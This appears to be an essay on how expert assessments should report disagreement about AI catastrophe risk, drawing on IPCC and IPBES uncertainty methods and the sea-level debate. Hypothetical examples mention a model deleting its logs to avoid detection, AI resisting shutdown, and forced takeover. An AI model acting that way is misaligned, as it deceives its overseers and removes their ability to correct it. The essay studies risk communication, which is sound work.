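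Suppose two experts think there is a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100. Both also think there is a 15% chance of a peaceful replacement, in which people have fewer and fewer children, hand their institutions over to AI systems, and eventually die out. The first expert thinks the peaceful replacement would be the worst event in history. The second thinks the AI systems would be humanity's descendants and might lead better lives than people do.

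Two experts who expect the same future can still give different chances of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if they define "catastrophe" differently. If the first says 18% and the second says 3%, only the second would accept "very unlikely" (0–10%) on the IPCC's scale.

A definition that counts every form of human extinction would raise the second expert's answer to 18%. He would probably object to the name "catastrophe", but a team could avoid this by writing "human extinction" in the finding. Wording the finding this neutrally is harder for outcomes short of extinction. AI Impacts asks about disempowerment that is as "severe" as extinction, so a respondent has to decide how bad disempowerment would be before estimating its probability.

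Some respondents may not consider human disempowerment bad. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, while between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that answers to two of the survey's questions would be consistent if some people considered severe disempowerment good, but then realised they had misread which questions the post was comparing. Such views could still explain a small part of the difference between the 38% and the higher shares, but so could the different answer formats.

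Questions about concern mix probability and severity even more. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 43% of researchers thought a catastrophe caused by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that, when the same question was asked in 2023, a scenario might have seemed concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers can't show which. Portfolio also reports a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability could still name something already happening, such as misinformation, as their main concern.

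Stevenson also observed that people's attitudes often depend on their beliefs. The second expert might welcome AI successors only because he thinks they would be conscious. If he came to believe they would have no experiences, he might be as horrified as his colleague. The team should therefore ask both experts why they judge the outcome as they do. If their reasons include a factual claim about AI consciousness, the team can rate agreement on that claim as a separate finding.

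### How much proof to demand

Two experts can also agree on a probability and on how bad each outcome would be, and still vote differently on a finding. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis. No hypothesis is completely certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, one would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

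Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. It has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*)*a* and the expected cost of rejecting is *pb*, so accepting is the better choice when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose two experts both give a 30% chance to the finding that "by 2030, some AI systems will be able to copy themselves and resist being shut down". The first thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she accepts the finding at any probability above 10%. The second thinks the two errors would be equally bad, so he accepts it only above 50%. If the team asks them whether they accept the finding, it will record one vote for and one against, even though their forecasts are the same.

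Arguments over the burden of proof are often disagreements about these thresholds. With a threshold of 10%, those who think AI is safe have to show that the danger is small. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad as a missed danger, the threshold rises to 90%, and those who warn of danger have to prove it.

Asking for probabilities instead of votes would not fully solve the problem. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in a 1956 reply to Rudner that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act on it. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability, such as 30%, must still decide that the evidence for this figure is good enough to report.

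Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in 2000 that the problem starts even earlier. She examined studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat livers showed cancer. Different readings of the same slides gave different results. Someone has more reason to count a doubtful slide as cancer if they worry more about missing a danger than about needless regulation.

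AI researchers face similar choices. Suppose a model deletes some of its own logs in 40 out of 1,000 tests. In 8 of these its recorded reasoning mentions avoiding detection, and in the other 32 the purpose is unclear. A cautious researcher might report deception in 4% of tests and a sceptical one in 0.8%. Two experts who relied on different figures would give different probabilities, partly because the researchers had made different value judgements. A team can correct for this only if it asks how researchers classified their data.

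In the IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that they can construct a finding to minimise false positives or false negatives, and that each choice emphasises different information. An AI team could write "tests have not established that current models deceive their users deliberately" or "tests have not ruled out that they do". Both could be true, and experts who agree about the tests might still disagree about which one belongs in the summary. The guidance also suggests that the traceable account may describe the "standards of evidence applied", so a team could state its threshold there.

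Some disputes over standards do change probabilities. Suppose two experts start at a 5% probability of catastrophe and read the same theoretical argument that advanced AI systems will seek power. The first thinks the argument multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, which brings her to about 21%. The second thinks such arguments have a poor record and gives this one no weight, so he stays at 5%. They disagree about what the argument shows, so the agreement rating should reflect the gap even though they know the same facts.

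### A procedure for sorting a dispute

A team can separate these sources by working through five steps:

1. Write the terms, the time limit and any condition into the finding.
2. Ask every expert for a new estimate.
3. Let the experts exchange evidence and revise their estimates.
4. Ask for the probability of each possible outcome, described without words such as "bad", and ask separately how bad it would be.
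5. Record the gap that remains and each side's reasons for it.

Experts address definitions first because they can't usefully exchange evidence about a claim they understand differently. They discuss values after that exchange because, as Stevenson noticed, people's attitudes may change when their beliefs about the facts change.

Two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Ana says 40% and Ben says 2%. Ana was thinking of extinction or permanent loss of control at any time, given that AI comes to surpass people at nearly everything. Ben was thinking only of extinction by 2100, whether or not AI becomes that capable.

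The team settles on this finding: "By 2100, AI will cause human extinction or a severe and permanent loss of human control." Ana thinks there is a 75% chance that AI will surpass people by 2100. If it does, she thinks there is a 32% chance of extinction or such a loss of control by then, so her new estimate is 24%. Ben adds 4 points for loss of control without extinction, which brings his estimate to 6%. The gap between them is now 18 points.

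They then exchange evidence. Ben shows Ana that other laboratories failed to repeat an experiment she had relied on, and she drops to 20%. Ana shows Ben a report of an incident he hadn't read about, and he rises to 8%, leaving a gap of 12 points.

Finally, the team asks about three separate outcomes:

| Outcome by 2100 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% | 3% |
| AI systems take control permanently, against people's wishes | 10% | 5% |
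| People choose to hand control to AI systems, permanently | 6% | 6% |

Ana and Ben both give a chosen handover the same probability. Ana had counted it as a "severe" loss of control because she thinks it would be terrible, and Ben had left it out because he thinks it would be acceptable. Their estimates are 14% and 8% if the finding excludes it, and 20% and 14% if the finding includes it. Either way, the remaining 6-point gap comes from a dispute about how easily AI systems could take control by force.

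| Stage | Ana | Ben | Gap | Ana's odds divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 33 |
| Same terms, time limit and condition | 24% | 6% | 18 points | 4.9 |
| After exchanging evidence | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 2.9 |
| Chosen handover excluded for both | 14% | 8% | 6 points | 1.9 |

Definitions accounted for 20 points of the original 38-point gap between the two estimates, unshared evidence for 6 and values for 6, which leaves a gap of 6 points. The estimates originally differed by a factor of twenty and are now within a factor of two, so the team may be able to state an order of magnitude and assign a confidence level.

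How much each step removes depends on the order of the steps. If Ana's original 40% included 12 points for a chosen handover, asking about values first would have removed 12 points instead of 6, and then fixing the definitions would have removed 14 instead of 20. The remainder would still have been 6 points. A team can therefore report the remainder with more confidence than a claim such as "half of the dispute is about definitions".

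Most disputes are harder to sort out than Ana and Ben's. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration used the same definition and date but still disagreed widely after weeks of argument. They were much closer on the thousand-year question, but that question covered both a different period and different outcomes. A team that changed one feature of the question at a time could tell which one mattered.

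Exchanging evidence may help more with people new to the subject, as many respondents in Field's survey were. Each expert who changes their estimate should say which piece of evidence changed it, so that the team can tell whether the expert was persuaded or just deferred to others.

Because the answer format can change estimates so much, the team should also ask each question in two formats, such as a percentage and "one chance in how many?". If Ben answers 8% in the first format and one in a thousand in the second, the 6-point gap between him and Ana is not yet good evidence that they disagree.

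A team can't hold these conversations with 1,500 survey respondents. But a survey can define its terms, list outcomes separately, and use another question to ask how bad they would be, so only the exchange of evidence needs a small group.

### Can facts and values be separated at all?

One objection to this procedure is that words such as "catastrophe" and "control" both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these thick concepts, and "cruel" is a standard example. Calling a teacher cruel describes how he behaves and also condemns it, and it is hard to say which behaviour counts as cruel without sharing some of the disapproval.

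Experts can also disagree about what counts as "control". Suppose that in 2100 an elected government relies on an AI system's advice for 99% of its decisions. It could overrule the system but never does. One expert says people are still in control because they can reject the advice. Another says they have lost control because nobody understands the decisions well enough to judge when to reject it. They disagree partly about what kind of control is worth having.

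The team could replace "control" with descriptions that people can check. It could ask whether the government could switch the system off within a day without losing electricity or food supplies, and whether officials had overruled it in the past ten years. But the choice of descriptions reflects a view of what matters. A team that asked only about electricity and food would leave out people's understanding of the decisions, which the second expert cares about most.

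The objection is right that a team can't list outcomes without making value judgements, but experts' answers to questions about those outcomes need not depend on their values as much. Ana and Ben have opposed views of a chosen handover but could still give it the same probability. Their estimates of a forced takeover also had a clear meaning, whatever each thought about the handover.

To check how well it has separated disputes over definitions and values from disputes over evidence, a team could write twenty short descriptions of possible futures and ask experts with opposed values which ones fit the finding. If the experts sort nineteen of them the same way, the wording is clear enough to compare their probabilities. If they disagree on eight, the team should rewrite the finding or split it. If no rewording helps, the team should treat the variable as ambiguous and give no confidence level.

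Separating these disputes is useful even when the separation is incomplete. The procedure reduced the gap between Ana and Ben from 38 points to 6. If the team had misclassified some borderline futures and the true remaining gap were 4 or 9 points, it would still have a much better idea of what they disagree about than it had from their first answers.

### Why only the remainder should lower the rating

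Ana and Ben both assign 6% to a chosen handover, and Ben's approval of it is no reason to doubt that figure. If the team lowered its agreement rating because they disagree about whether the handover would be good, readers would think the forecast was less reliable than it is. A dispute over the meaning of "catastrophe" is also no reason to doubt a finding that no longer contains the word.

This rule also makes the rating harder to manipulate. If disputes over definitions and values could lower a finding's rating, anyone who disliked the finding could lower it by insisting on another definition, without offering any evidence.

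A team should treat a difference between two estimates as a dispute over evidence until it has fixed the terms, asked the experts again, and shown that the gap closes. Before then, it has no grounds for classifying the difference any other way. Without this requirement, a team could dismiss an inconvenient split as "just semantics" or "just values".

Disputes that don't affect the rating can matter more to a government than those that do. Suppose an assessment reports high agreement that there is a 6% chance of people permanently handing control to AI systems, but doesn't mention that half its experts would welcome this. A minister could assume that they all want to prevent it. If the assessment also leaves out the experts' thresholds for accepting a finding, she can't tell whether those who didn't accept one thought it improbable or merely unproven. And if it doesn't mention that its authors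 considered a broader definition of catastrophe, she won't know that using it could have doubled the headline figure.

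## How an assessment can report a split

Suppose a team takes twenty experts through the procedure that Ana and Ben followed. Ten still put the chance of extinction or a severe and permanent loss of human control by 2100 at about 1%, and the other ten put it at about 30%. All twenty define the outcome the same way and have read the same evidence. The team now has to write a sentence or two for a minister who may not read the chapter.

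### "Low agreement" and nothing else

If the team also judges the evidence to be limited, the IPCC's rules allow it to publish only the two summary terms. The minister might then read:

> AI catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely (limited evidence, low agreement).

This is accurate, because ten experts accept "very unlikely" and ten reject it. But the team could have written this instead, with equal accuracy:

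> The chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is at least 10% (limited evidence, low agreement).

The rating is the same in both sentences, but each states one camp's opinion and puts the other's in brackets. A minister who skips the brackets would get opposite impressions from the two sentences.

A neutral statement, such as "experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophe is", is short and avoids both taking sides and false precision. But it contains no number, so it could describe either a dispute between 0.001% and 0.1% or one between 1% and 30%, and a government might respond very differently to the two.

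### The biodiversity panel's "unresolved"

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate. In its guide for authors, it replaces the IPCC's nine cells with four and gives each a name:

| | Limited evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
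| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

CSIRO's *IPBES four-box model* traces the scheme to Moss and Schneider, who wrote guidance in 2000 for the IPCC's third report. They called the bottom-right box "competing explanations", a more informative label than "unresolved".

A finding is "unresolved" if several independent studies exist and their conclusions conflict. In one example from the guide, the panel's assessment of pollinators states that managed honey bees and their escaped descendants have changed which native plants pollinators visit in regions outside the bees' original range, and adds "(unresolved)". As with the bare "low agreement", the reader learns that studies disagree but sees only one side's conclusion.

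The split over AI catastrophe might not even qualify as "unresolved". With limited evidence it would belong in the other box:

> AI catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely (inconclusive).

The IPBES glossary defines "inconclusive" as limited evidence with major gaps in knowledge, and doesn't mention disagreement. The minister would probably conclude from that label that nobody knows much, when two groups of experts hold firm and opposed opinions. "Unresolved" would better suit a narrower question, such as whether current models deliberately deceive users, if many laboratories had tested this and got conflicting results.

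IPBES also advises authors to avoid "unresolved" where possible and to reword findings in terms of what is known. An AI assessment that followed this advice could replace the disputed probability with "nobody has solved alignment", which both camps might accept. That is worth reporting, but it doesn't answer the government's question. IPBES partly guards against this by telling authors not to leave out controversial events with a very low probability and severe consequences just to reach consensus.

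Its definition of agreement is broader than the IPCC's, covering agreement in the data, in the literature and among experts, "not just across the author team". But all three go into one rating, even though they can differ. If most papers on AI catastrophe supported the worried camp while a survey of experts was evenly split, an author would not know which to report.

### A range of views, or a rating for each camp

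The team could drop the labels and describe what the experts think:

> Expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 range from 1% to 30%.

The range shows the minister how large the disagreement is, but she may assume the estimates are spread evenly across it and settle on the middle, about 15%, which none of the experts believes. Adding "with about half near each end and few between" would prevent this. One more expert at 99% would also stretch the range to 1–99%, so quartiles are safer in a large survey. A team reporting the fourth AI Impacts survey could write that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

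A range gives no reasons. The team could supply them by rating each camp separately:

> Researchers who expect AI systems to remain controllable tools put the chance of catastrophe near 1% (high agreement within this group). Researchers who expect advanced systems to pursue goals of their own put it near 30% (high agreement within this group).

The minister can now ask her advisers which expectation looks better supported, and watch for evidence that bears on it. Unlike a minority statement, this form also gives both sides' reasons in the same place. However, it gives the camps equal space whether the field is split evenly or 95 to 5, so the team should state the camps' relative sizes if it knows them. It also presents each camp as united, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed among themselves.

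Before a team attaches the numbers to assumptions instead of people, it has to ask each camp for its estimate under the other camp's assumption. Suppose the team wants to write "if advanced systems pursue goals of their own, the chance is 30%; if they don't, it is 1%". This would be a better finding than a number for each camp if both camps accepted both halves, because they would then disagree only about whether advanced systems will pursue goals of their own. But sceptics may reject the first half. Those in the collaboration expected their median estimate to reach only 1% even if testers found that AI could evade shutdown.

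### Probability ranges at several levels of confidence

A more ambitious form gives two or more probability ranges for the same event, each with its own confidence level. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill developed this form in *Climate Change Assessments* to connect the IPCC's confidence ratings with decision theory.

They illustrate it with climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The IPCC's fifth report said with medium confidence that a value above 6 °C was very unlikely, meaning a probability of 0–10%. Bradley and colleagues imagine that the authors reached this finding by sorting possible probability distributions by how plausible they are:

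1. The most plausible set contains two distributions. One gives almost no chance of more than 6 °C and the other gives just under 10%. The authors can therefore say with medium confidence that the chance is below 10%.
2. The next set keeps those two and adds three less plausible ones. The most alarming of the three gives a 20% chance. The authors can therefore say with high confidence that the chance is below 20%.

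An assessment can report a narrow range with lower confidence and a wider range with higher confidence, because the wider range is more likely to include the right answer. The two statements are compatible, and a reader learns more from both than from either alone. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC had reported the same outcome at two confidence levels, and they see no good reason for its habit of choosing one.

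They also think the choice of level is partly a value judgement, because it should depend on what is at stake. Authors who publish only one level make that judgement for every reader. In Hill's earlier decision model, people need more confidence for weightier decisions, so they use a wider set of probabilities. Someone deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket can rely on a best guess about the chance of being caught, but a decision about building a nuclear plant near a town should take less plausible estimates into account too.

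For AI catastrophe, the minister might read:

> The chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 1% (medium confidence) and no more than 30% (high confidence).

This looks more informative than anything so far, but the team could write it only by deciding that the 1% camp was more plausible. The same twenty estimates would support other versions:

| Camp the team finds more plausible | Medium confidence | High confidence |
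|---|---|---|
| The 1% camp | About 1% | 1–30% |
| The 30% camp | About 30% | 1–30% |
| Neither | 1–30% | Wider than 1–30%, by an unknown amount |

A team that publishes either of the first two has taken a side. If it takes no side, it has to return to reporting a range, and it can't tell from either camp's estimates how much wider the high-confidence range should be. It would also be assigning confidence levels that the IPCC's rules don't allow when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

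### Can authors rank the probabilities?

Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that author teams couldn't carry out this proposal coherently. Her argument depends on what the probabilities in the sets are supposed to be.

The probabilities could be objective chances, like the chance that a particular coin lands heads. Confidence would then express how sure the authors are that the true chance is within the set. Harris accepts that this makes sense, but distributions for climate sensitivity mostly reflect gaps in knowledge, not randomness in nature.

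The distributions could instead represent degrees of belief that are reasonable given all the evidence. For most climate quantities, authors don't have a set of such distributions to sort. Even for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied for decades, Harris can point to very few attempts to combine all the lines of evidence into one distribution. Authors who had a full set would still need criteria for calling one reasonable distribution more plausible than another, and Harris knows of no principled way to do this in statistics or philosophy.

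Sorting the distributions in published studies might avoid the shortage, but Harris thinks this would be worse, because each study typically uses only part of the evidence, such as temperature records or ancient climates. Nobody should hold a distribution based on partial evidence as an overall belief, so ranges built from these distributions would be arbitrary.

Only part of this applies to AI. An expert who says 30% is usually giving an overall opinion based on everything she knows, so a survey does give a team real beliefs to sort. The objection about ranking is harder to answer for AI than for climate, because ranking the estimates would largely mean ranking the two camps, whose dispute is what the team is trying to report.

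Still, the ranking matters less when the stakes are very high, as they are for a government facing a possible catastrophe. In the first two rows of the table, the high-confidence range is 1–30% whichever camp the team prefers. Under Hill's model, the government should use that range and ignore the medium-confidence figure, which is the only one the two teams would disagree about.

Bradley and colleagues also acknowledge that one group's "high confidence" may be another group's "medium". They propose developing a common scale for calibration. Harris thinks such a scale is very unlikely as long as nobody can say how to rank the distributions.

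### The dispute over Antarctic ice

Climate scientists have already had to report a split over a severe and poorly understood outcome. Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves help hold it in place. In 1978, the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warmer air and water could destroy these shelves and bring a "threat of disaster". He added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

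Scientists still disagree about how fast the ice could disappear. One contested mechanism is marine ice cliff instability, in which losing an ice shelf exposes a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight and leaves another tall cliff behind it. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* lists it among processes that are poorly understood but potentially critical.

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, distinguish uncertainty that one probability distribution can describe from "ambiguity", where experts can't agree on the distribution. They write that the first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projections. IPCC authors treated a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise within a century as improbable, although the early literature had presented it as ambiguous.

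The IPCC's fourth report, in 2007, projected that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. This range included ice flowing into the sea at recently observed rates but left out any rapid acceleration. The report noted this omission and estimated that the upper figures would be 10–20 cm higher if the flow increased in proportion to warming. It added that larger values could not be ruled out and that too little was known to give an upper bound. But the table still ended at 59 cm, and Hansen and other critics of the search for consensus objected partly to this.

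A caveat like this can easily get lost. Kopp and colleagues describe how information passes from research papers to the IPCC, then to regional assessments, and finally to building codes and land-use plans. People simplify it at each step and pay more attention to figures and tables than to the surrounding text. If an AI assessment explained a split only in its traceable account, the explanation would probably get lost in the same way.

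### What the experts added

Because ice-sheet models remained unreliable, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked experts for their own probabilities (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). Westaway explains that the method weights and combines the experts' judgements (*Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100*). In the usual version, experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know get more weight.

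The result was a distribution with a long upper tail. For high emissions, Bamber and colleagues found that the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 m, so the combined judgement gave about a 5% chance of a rise greater than 2 m. They recommended that planners consider scenarios above 2 m. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 m.

The IPCC's sixth report (2021) used this elicitation as one of four projections. Two others came from comparisons of ice-sheet models, and the fourth allowed for collapsing ice cliffs. The report gave two ranges instead of averaging all four. The medium-confidence range relied on the model comparisons, and the low-confidence range also included the elicitation and the ice-cliff projection. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 and stated separately, with low confidence,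 that a rise approaching 2 m couldn't be ruled out.

The sixth report's authors built each range from the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile among the distributions it covered, so under each distribution the true value has at least a 66% chance of lying inside the range. A wider range means more disagreement among the distributions. Kopp and colleagues note that the report used "likely" only for the medium-confidence range. They expect this presentation to make planners' work easier, though several of them worked on the report and are partly defending their own design.

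Bradley and colleagues' proposal gives the wider range higher confidence because it is more likely to contain the truth, whereas the sixth report gives the wider range lower confidence because it relies on processes that scientists understand less well. A reader who knew both approaches could get badly confused, so an AI assessment would have to specify which meaning of confidence it was using.

### Where the comparison with ice breaks down

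Written in the style of the sixth report, the AI finding might be:

> The chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 1%. A chance of 30%, which would require advanced AI systems to seek power on their own, cannot be ruled out (low confidence).

This has an advantage over AR4's approach, because the more alarming estimate is in the summary, where the minister will see it. But it makes the 1% look like the well-supported figure and the 30% like a speculative addition. There were grounds for that order in the sea-level case, because the medium-confidence range came from physical models that researchers can compare with satellite measurements and evidence of past ice loss. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe, so the 1% is as much a judgement as the 30%.

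Sea-level rise is also a sum of the centimetres contributed by warming water, melting glaciers and shrinking ice sheets, so an author can leave out one part and still report a meaningful total for the rest. But an estimate of AI catastrophe that left out power-seeking AI might omit most of what the worried camp fears.

Observations are also more useful for judging ice loss than AI risk. Scientists can measure how much ice Antarctica loses each year, and planners can start with cheap precautions and build higher defences if the sea approaches a chosen threshold. Incidents with AI systems provide some information, but the camps disagree about what they imply for more capable systems and whether there would be time to react. Planning to wait for clearer signs therefore means accepting part of the sceptics' view, that there would be time to react.

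The practice of showing the disputed projection beside the main one and naming the process behind the difference can still be used for AI. A team could present both camps' figures this way without declaring either the default.

### How readers take the wording

Readers also infer how much experts agree from words meant only to express probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. The experiments compared negative terms, such as the IPCC's "unlikely", with positive ones, such as "a small probability".

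In one experiment, 481 UK residents imagined a scientist in a televised round-table discussion. When the scientist called a temperature rise of 3 °C "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the scientist agreed with them. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it, 22% inferred disagreement and 47% inferred agreement, even though participants understood both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%.

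A round table may suggest an argument, so Juanchich and colleagues also tried newspaper headlines and statements from the IPCC. In the IPCC version, each of 802 people read one of four projections about warming of 3 °C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it:

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree | Average concern score |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 2.64 |
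| There is "a small probability" that it will | 59 | 2.66 |
| There is "a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 2.80 |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 2.70 |

The first two rows differ by 17 scientists, entirely because of the wording. So if a team's experts all thought AI catastrophe improbable, the team could still make them look divided by writing "unlikely". The numerical range did at least as well as the best verbal phrase, which is another reason to publish numbers.

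The effect was weaker for rainfall than for temperature, and weaker when the projected change was larger than participants expected. Some participants who read "unlikely" may simply have expected the warming themselves and assumed that most scientists did too. The participants all lived in the UK and answered no questions about AI, and Juanchich and colleagues say the effect still needs to be tested on policymakers and climate scientists.

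### Do people read "low agreement" as low risk?

The experiments didn't test the phrase "low agreement", and direct evidence on how readers understand it seems to be lacking. The word "low", especially next to "limited evidence", could lead a hurried reader to take "very unlikely (limited evidence, low agreement)" as three reasons not to worry, when the terms in brackets are a reason to doubt the "very unlikely".

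The results on concern offer some indirect but mixed evidence. In the IPCC experiment, people who read "unlikely" thought that fewer scientists agreed, but they were about as concerned as everyone else. In a later experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered concern about both temperature and winter rainfall, although for rainfall it didn't significantly change perceived agreement. These results suggest that people don't automatically treat disagreement among scientists as a sign of low risk, but that "unlikely" can make them worry less for other reasons.

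Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer-game experiment in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

Experts can mistake unsettled science for a low probability. According to Kopp and colleagues, early researchers warned that the science of rapid ice loss was unsettled, but the first three IPCC reports treated such loss as improbable. An AI team could make the same mistake if it treated an unproven argument for catastrophe as a reason to assign catastrophe a low probability.

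A team could avoid the phrase in its summary by writing "experts disagree about how large this risk is" and then giving the two camps' figures.

### What a decision-maker can do with each form

Suppose the minister is considering a safety requirement for the most capable AI systems. The requirement would cost 5 units and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100. It is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 10%. At 1%, it would reduce the expected loss by only 0.5 units, and at 30%, by 15.

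| What the assessment gives her | What she can conclude about the requirement |
|---|---|
| "Low agreement" | Nothing, because she has no number |
| "Unresolved" or "inconclusive" | Nothing, though she learns whether there is much evidence |
| A range of 1–30% | Her 10% threshold is inside the range, so the answer depends on who is right |
| A rating for each camp | The answer depends on whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own |
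| About 1% (medium confidence), 1–30% (high confidence) | Reject it on the first range, adopt it on the second if she plans for the worst case |
| A pooled figure of 15.5% | Adopt it |

Planning for the worst case means choosing the option with the better result under the most pessimistic probability in the range. At 30%, she would expect to lose 30 units without the requirement and 20 with it. Bradley and colleagues warn that this rule may be too cautious, since it ignores every other probability in the range. The rule also gives whoever selects the estimates a lot of influence over the decision, because including a single expert at 99% would set the worst case. Other rules average the best and worst cases, with weights that reflect how cautious the decision-maker is.

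The camp ratings are most useful if she can change the policy. A smaller measure that cost 0.2 units and cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter would save an expected 0.25 units if that chance is 1%, and 7.5 units if it is 30%. Both camps would consider it worthwhile, so she could adopt it without deciding between them. She could then fund research into the assumption that divides them before returning to the larger requirement.

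Some decision-makers will still want one number, perhaps because a cost-benefit analysis requires it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, defends them. He thinks a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to give up on expected value, and that people should do their best with the probabilities they have. The minister has to decide either way, and if she rejects the requirement, she is acting as if the chance were below 10%.

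Bradley and colleagues reply with an example involving two coins. Experts on the first coin agree that the chance of heads is one half. Among experts on the second, half are sure of heads and half are sure of tails. The average is one half for both coins, but it seems reasonable to have more confidence in the figure for the first. A person who used only the average couldn't prefer to bet on the first coin.

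An assessment can serve a reader who wants a single number by publishing a pooled figure alongside the pooling method and the split. For the split panel, the mean of 15.5% is above her 10% threshold and supports the requirement, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 6.2%, which is below the threshold and counts against it. If her threshold were 0.5% or 40%, she would reach the same decision using either pooled figure or either camp's estimate, so the split wouldn't matter to her. At 10%, the two camps' estimates lead to opposite decisions, and a single number would hide that disagreement.
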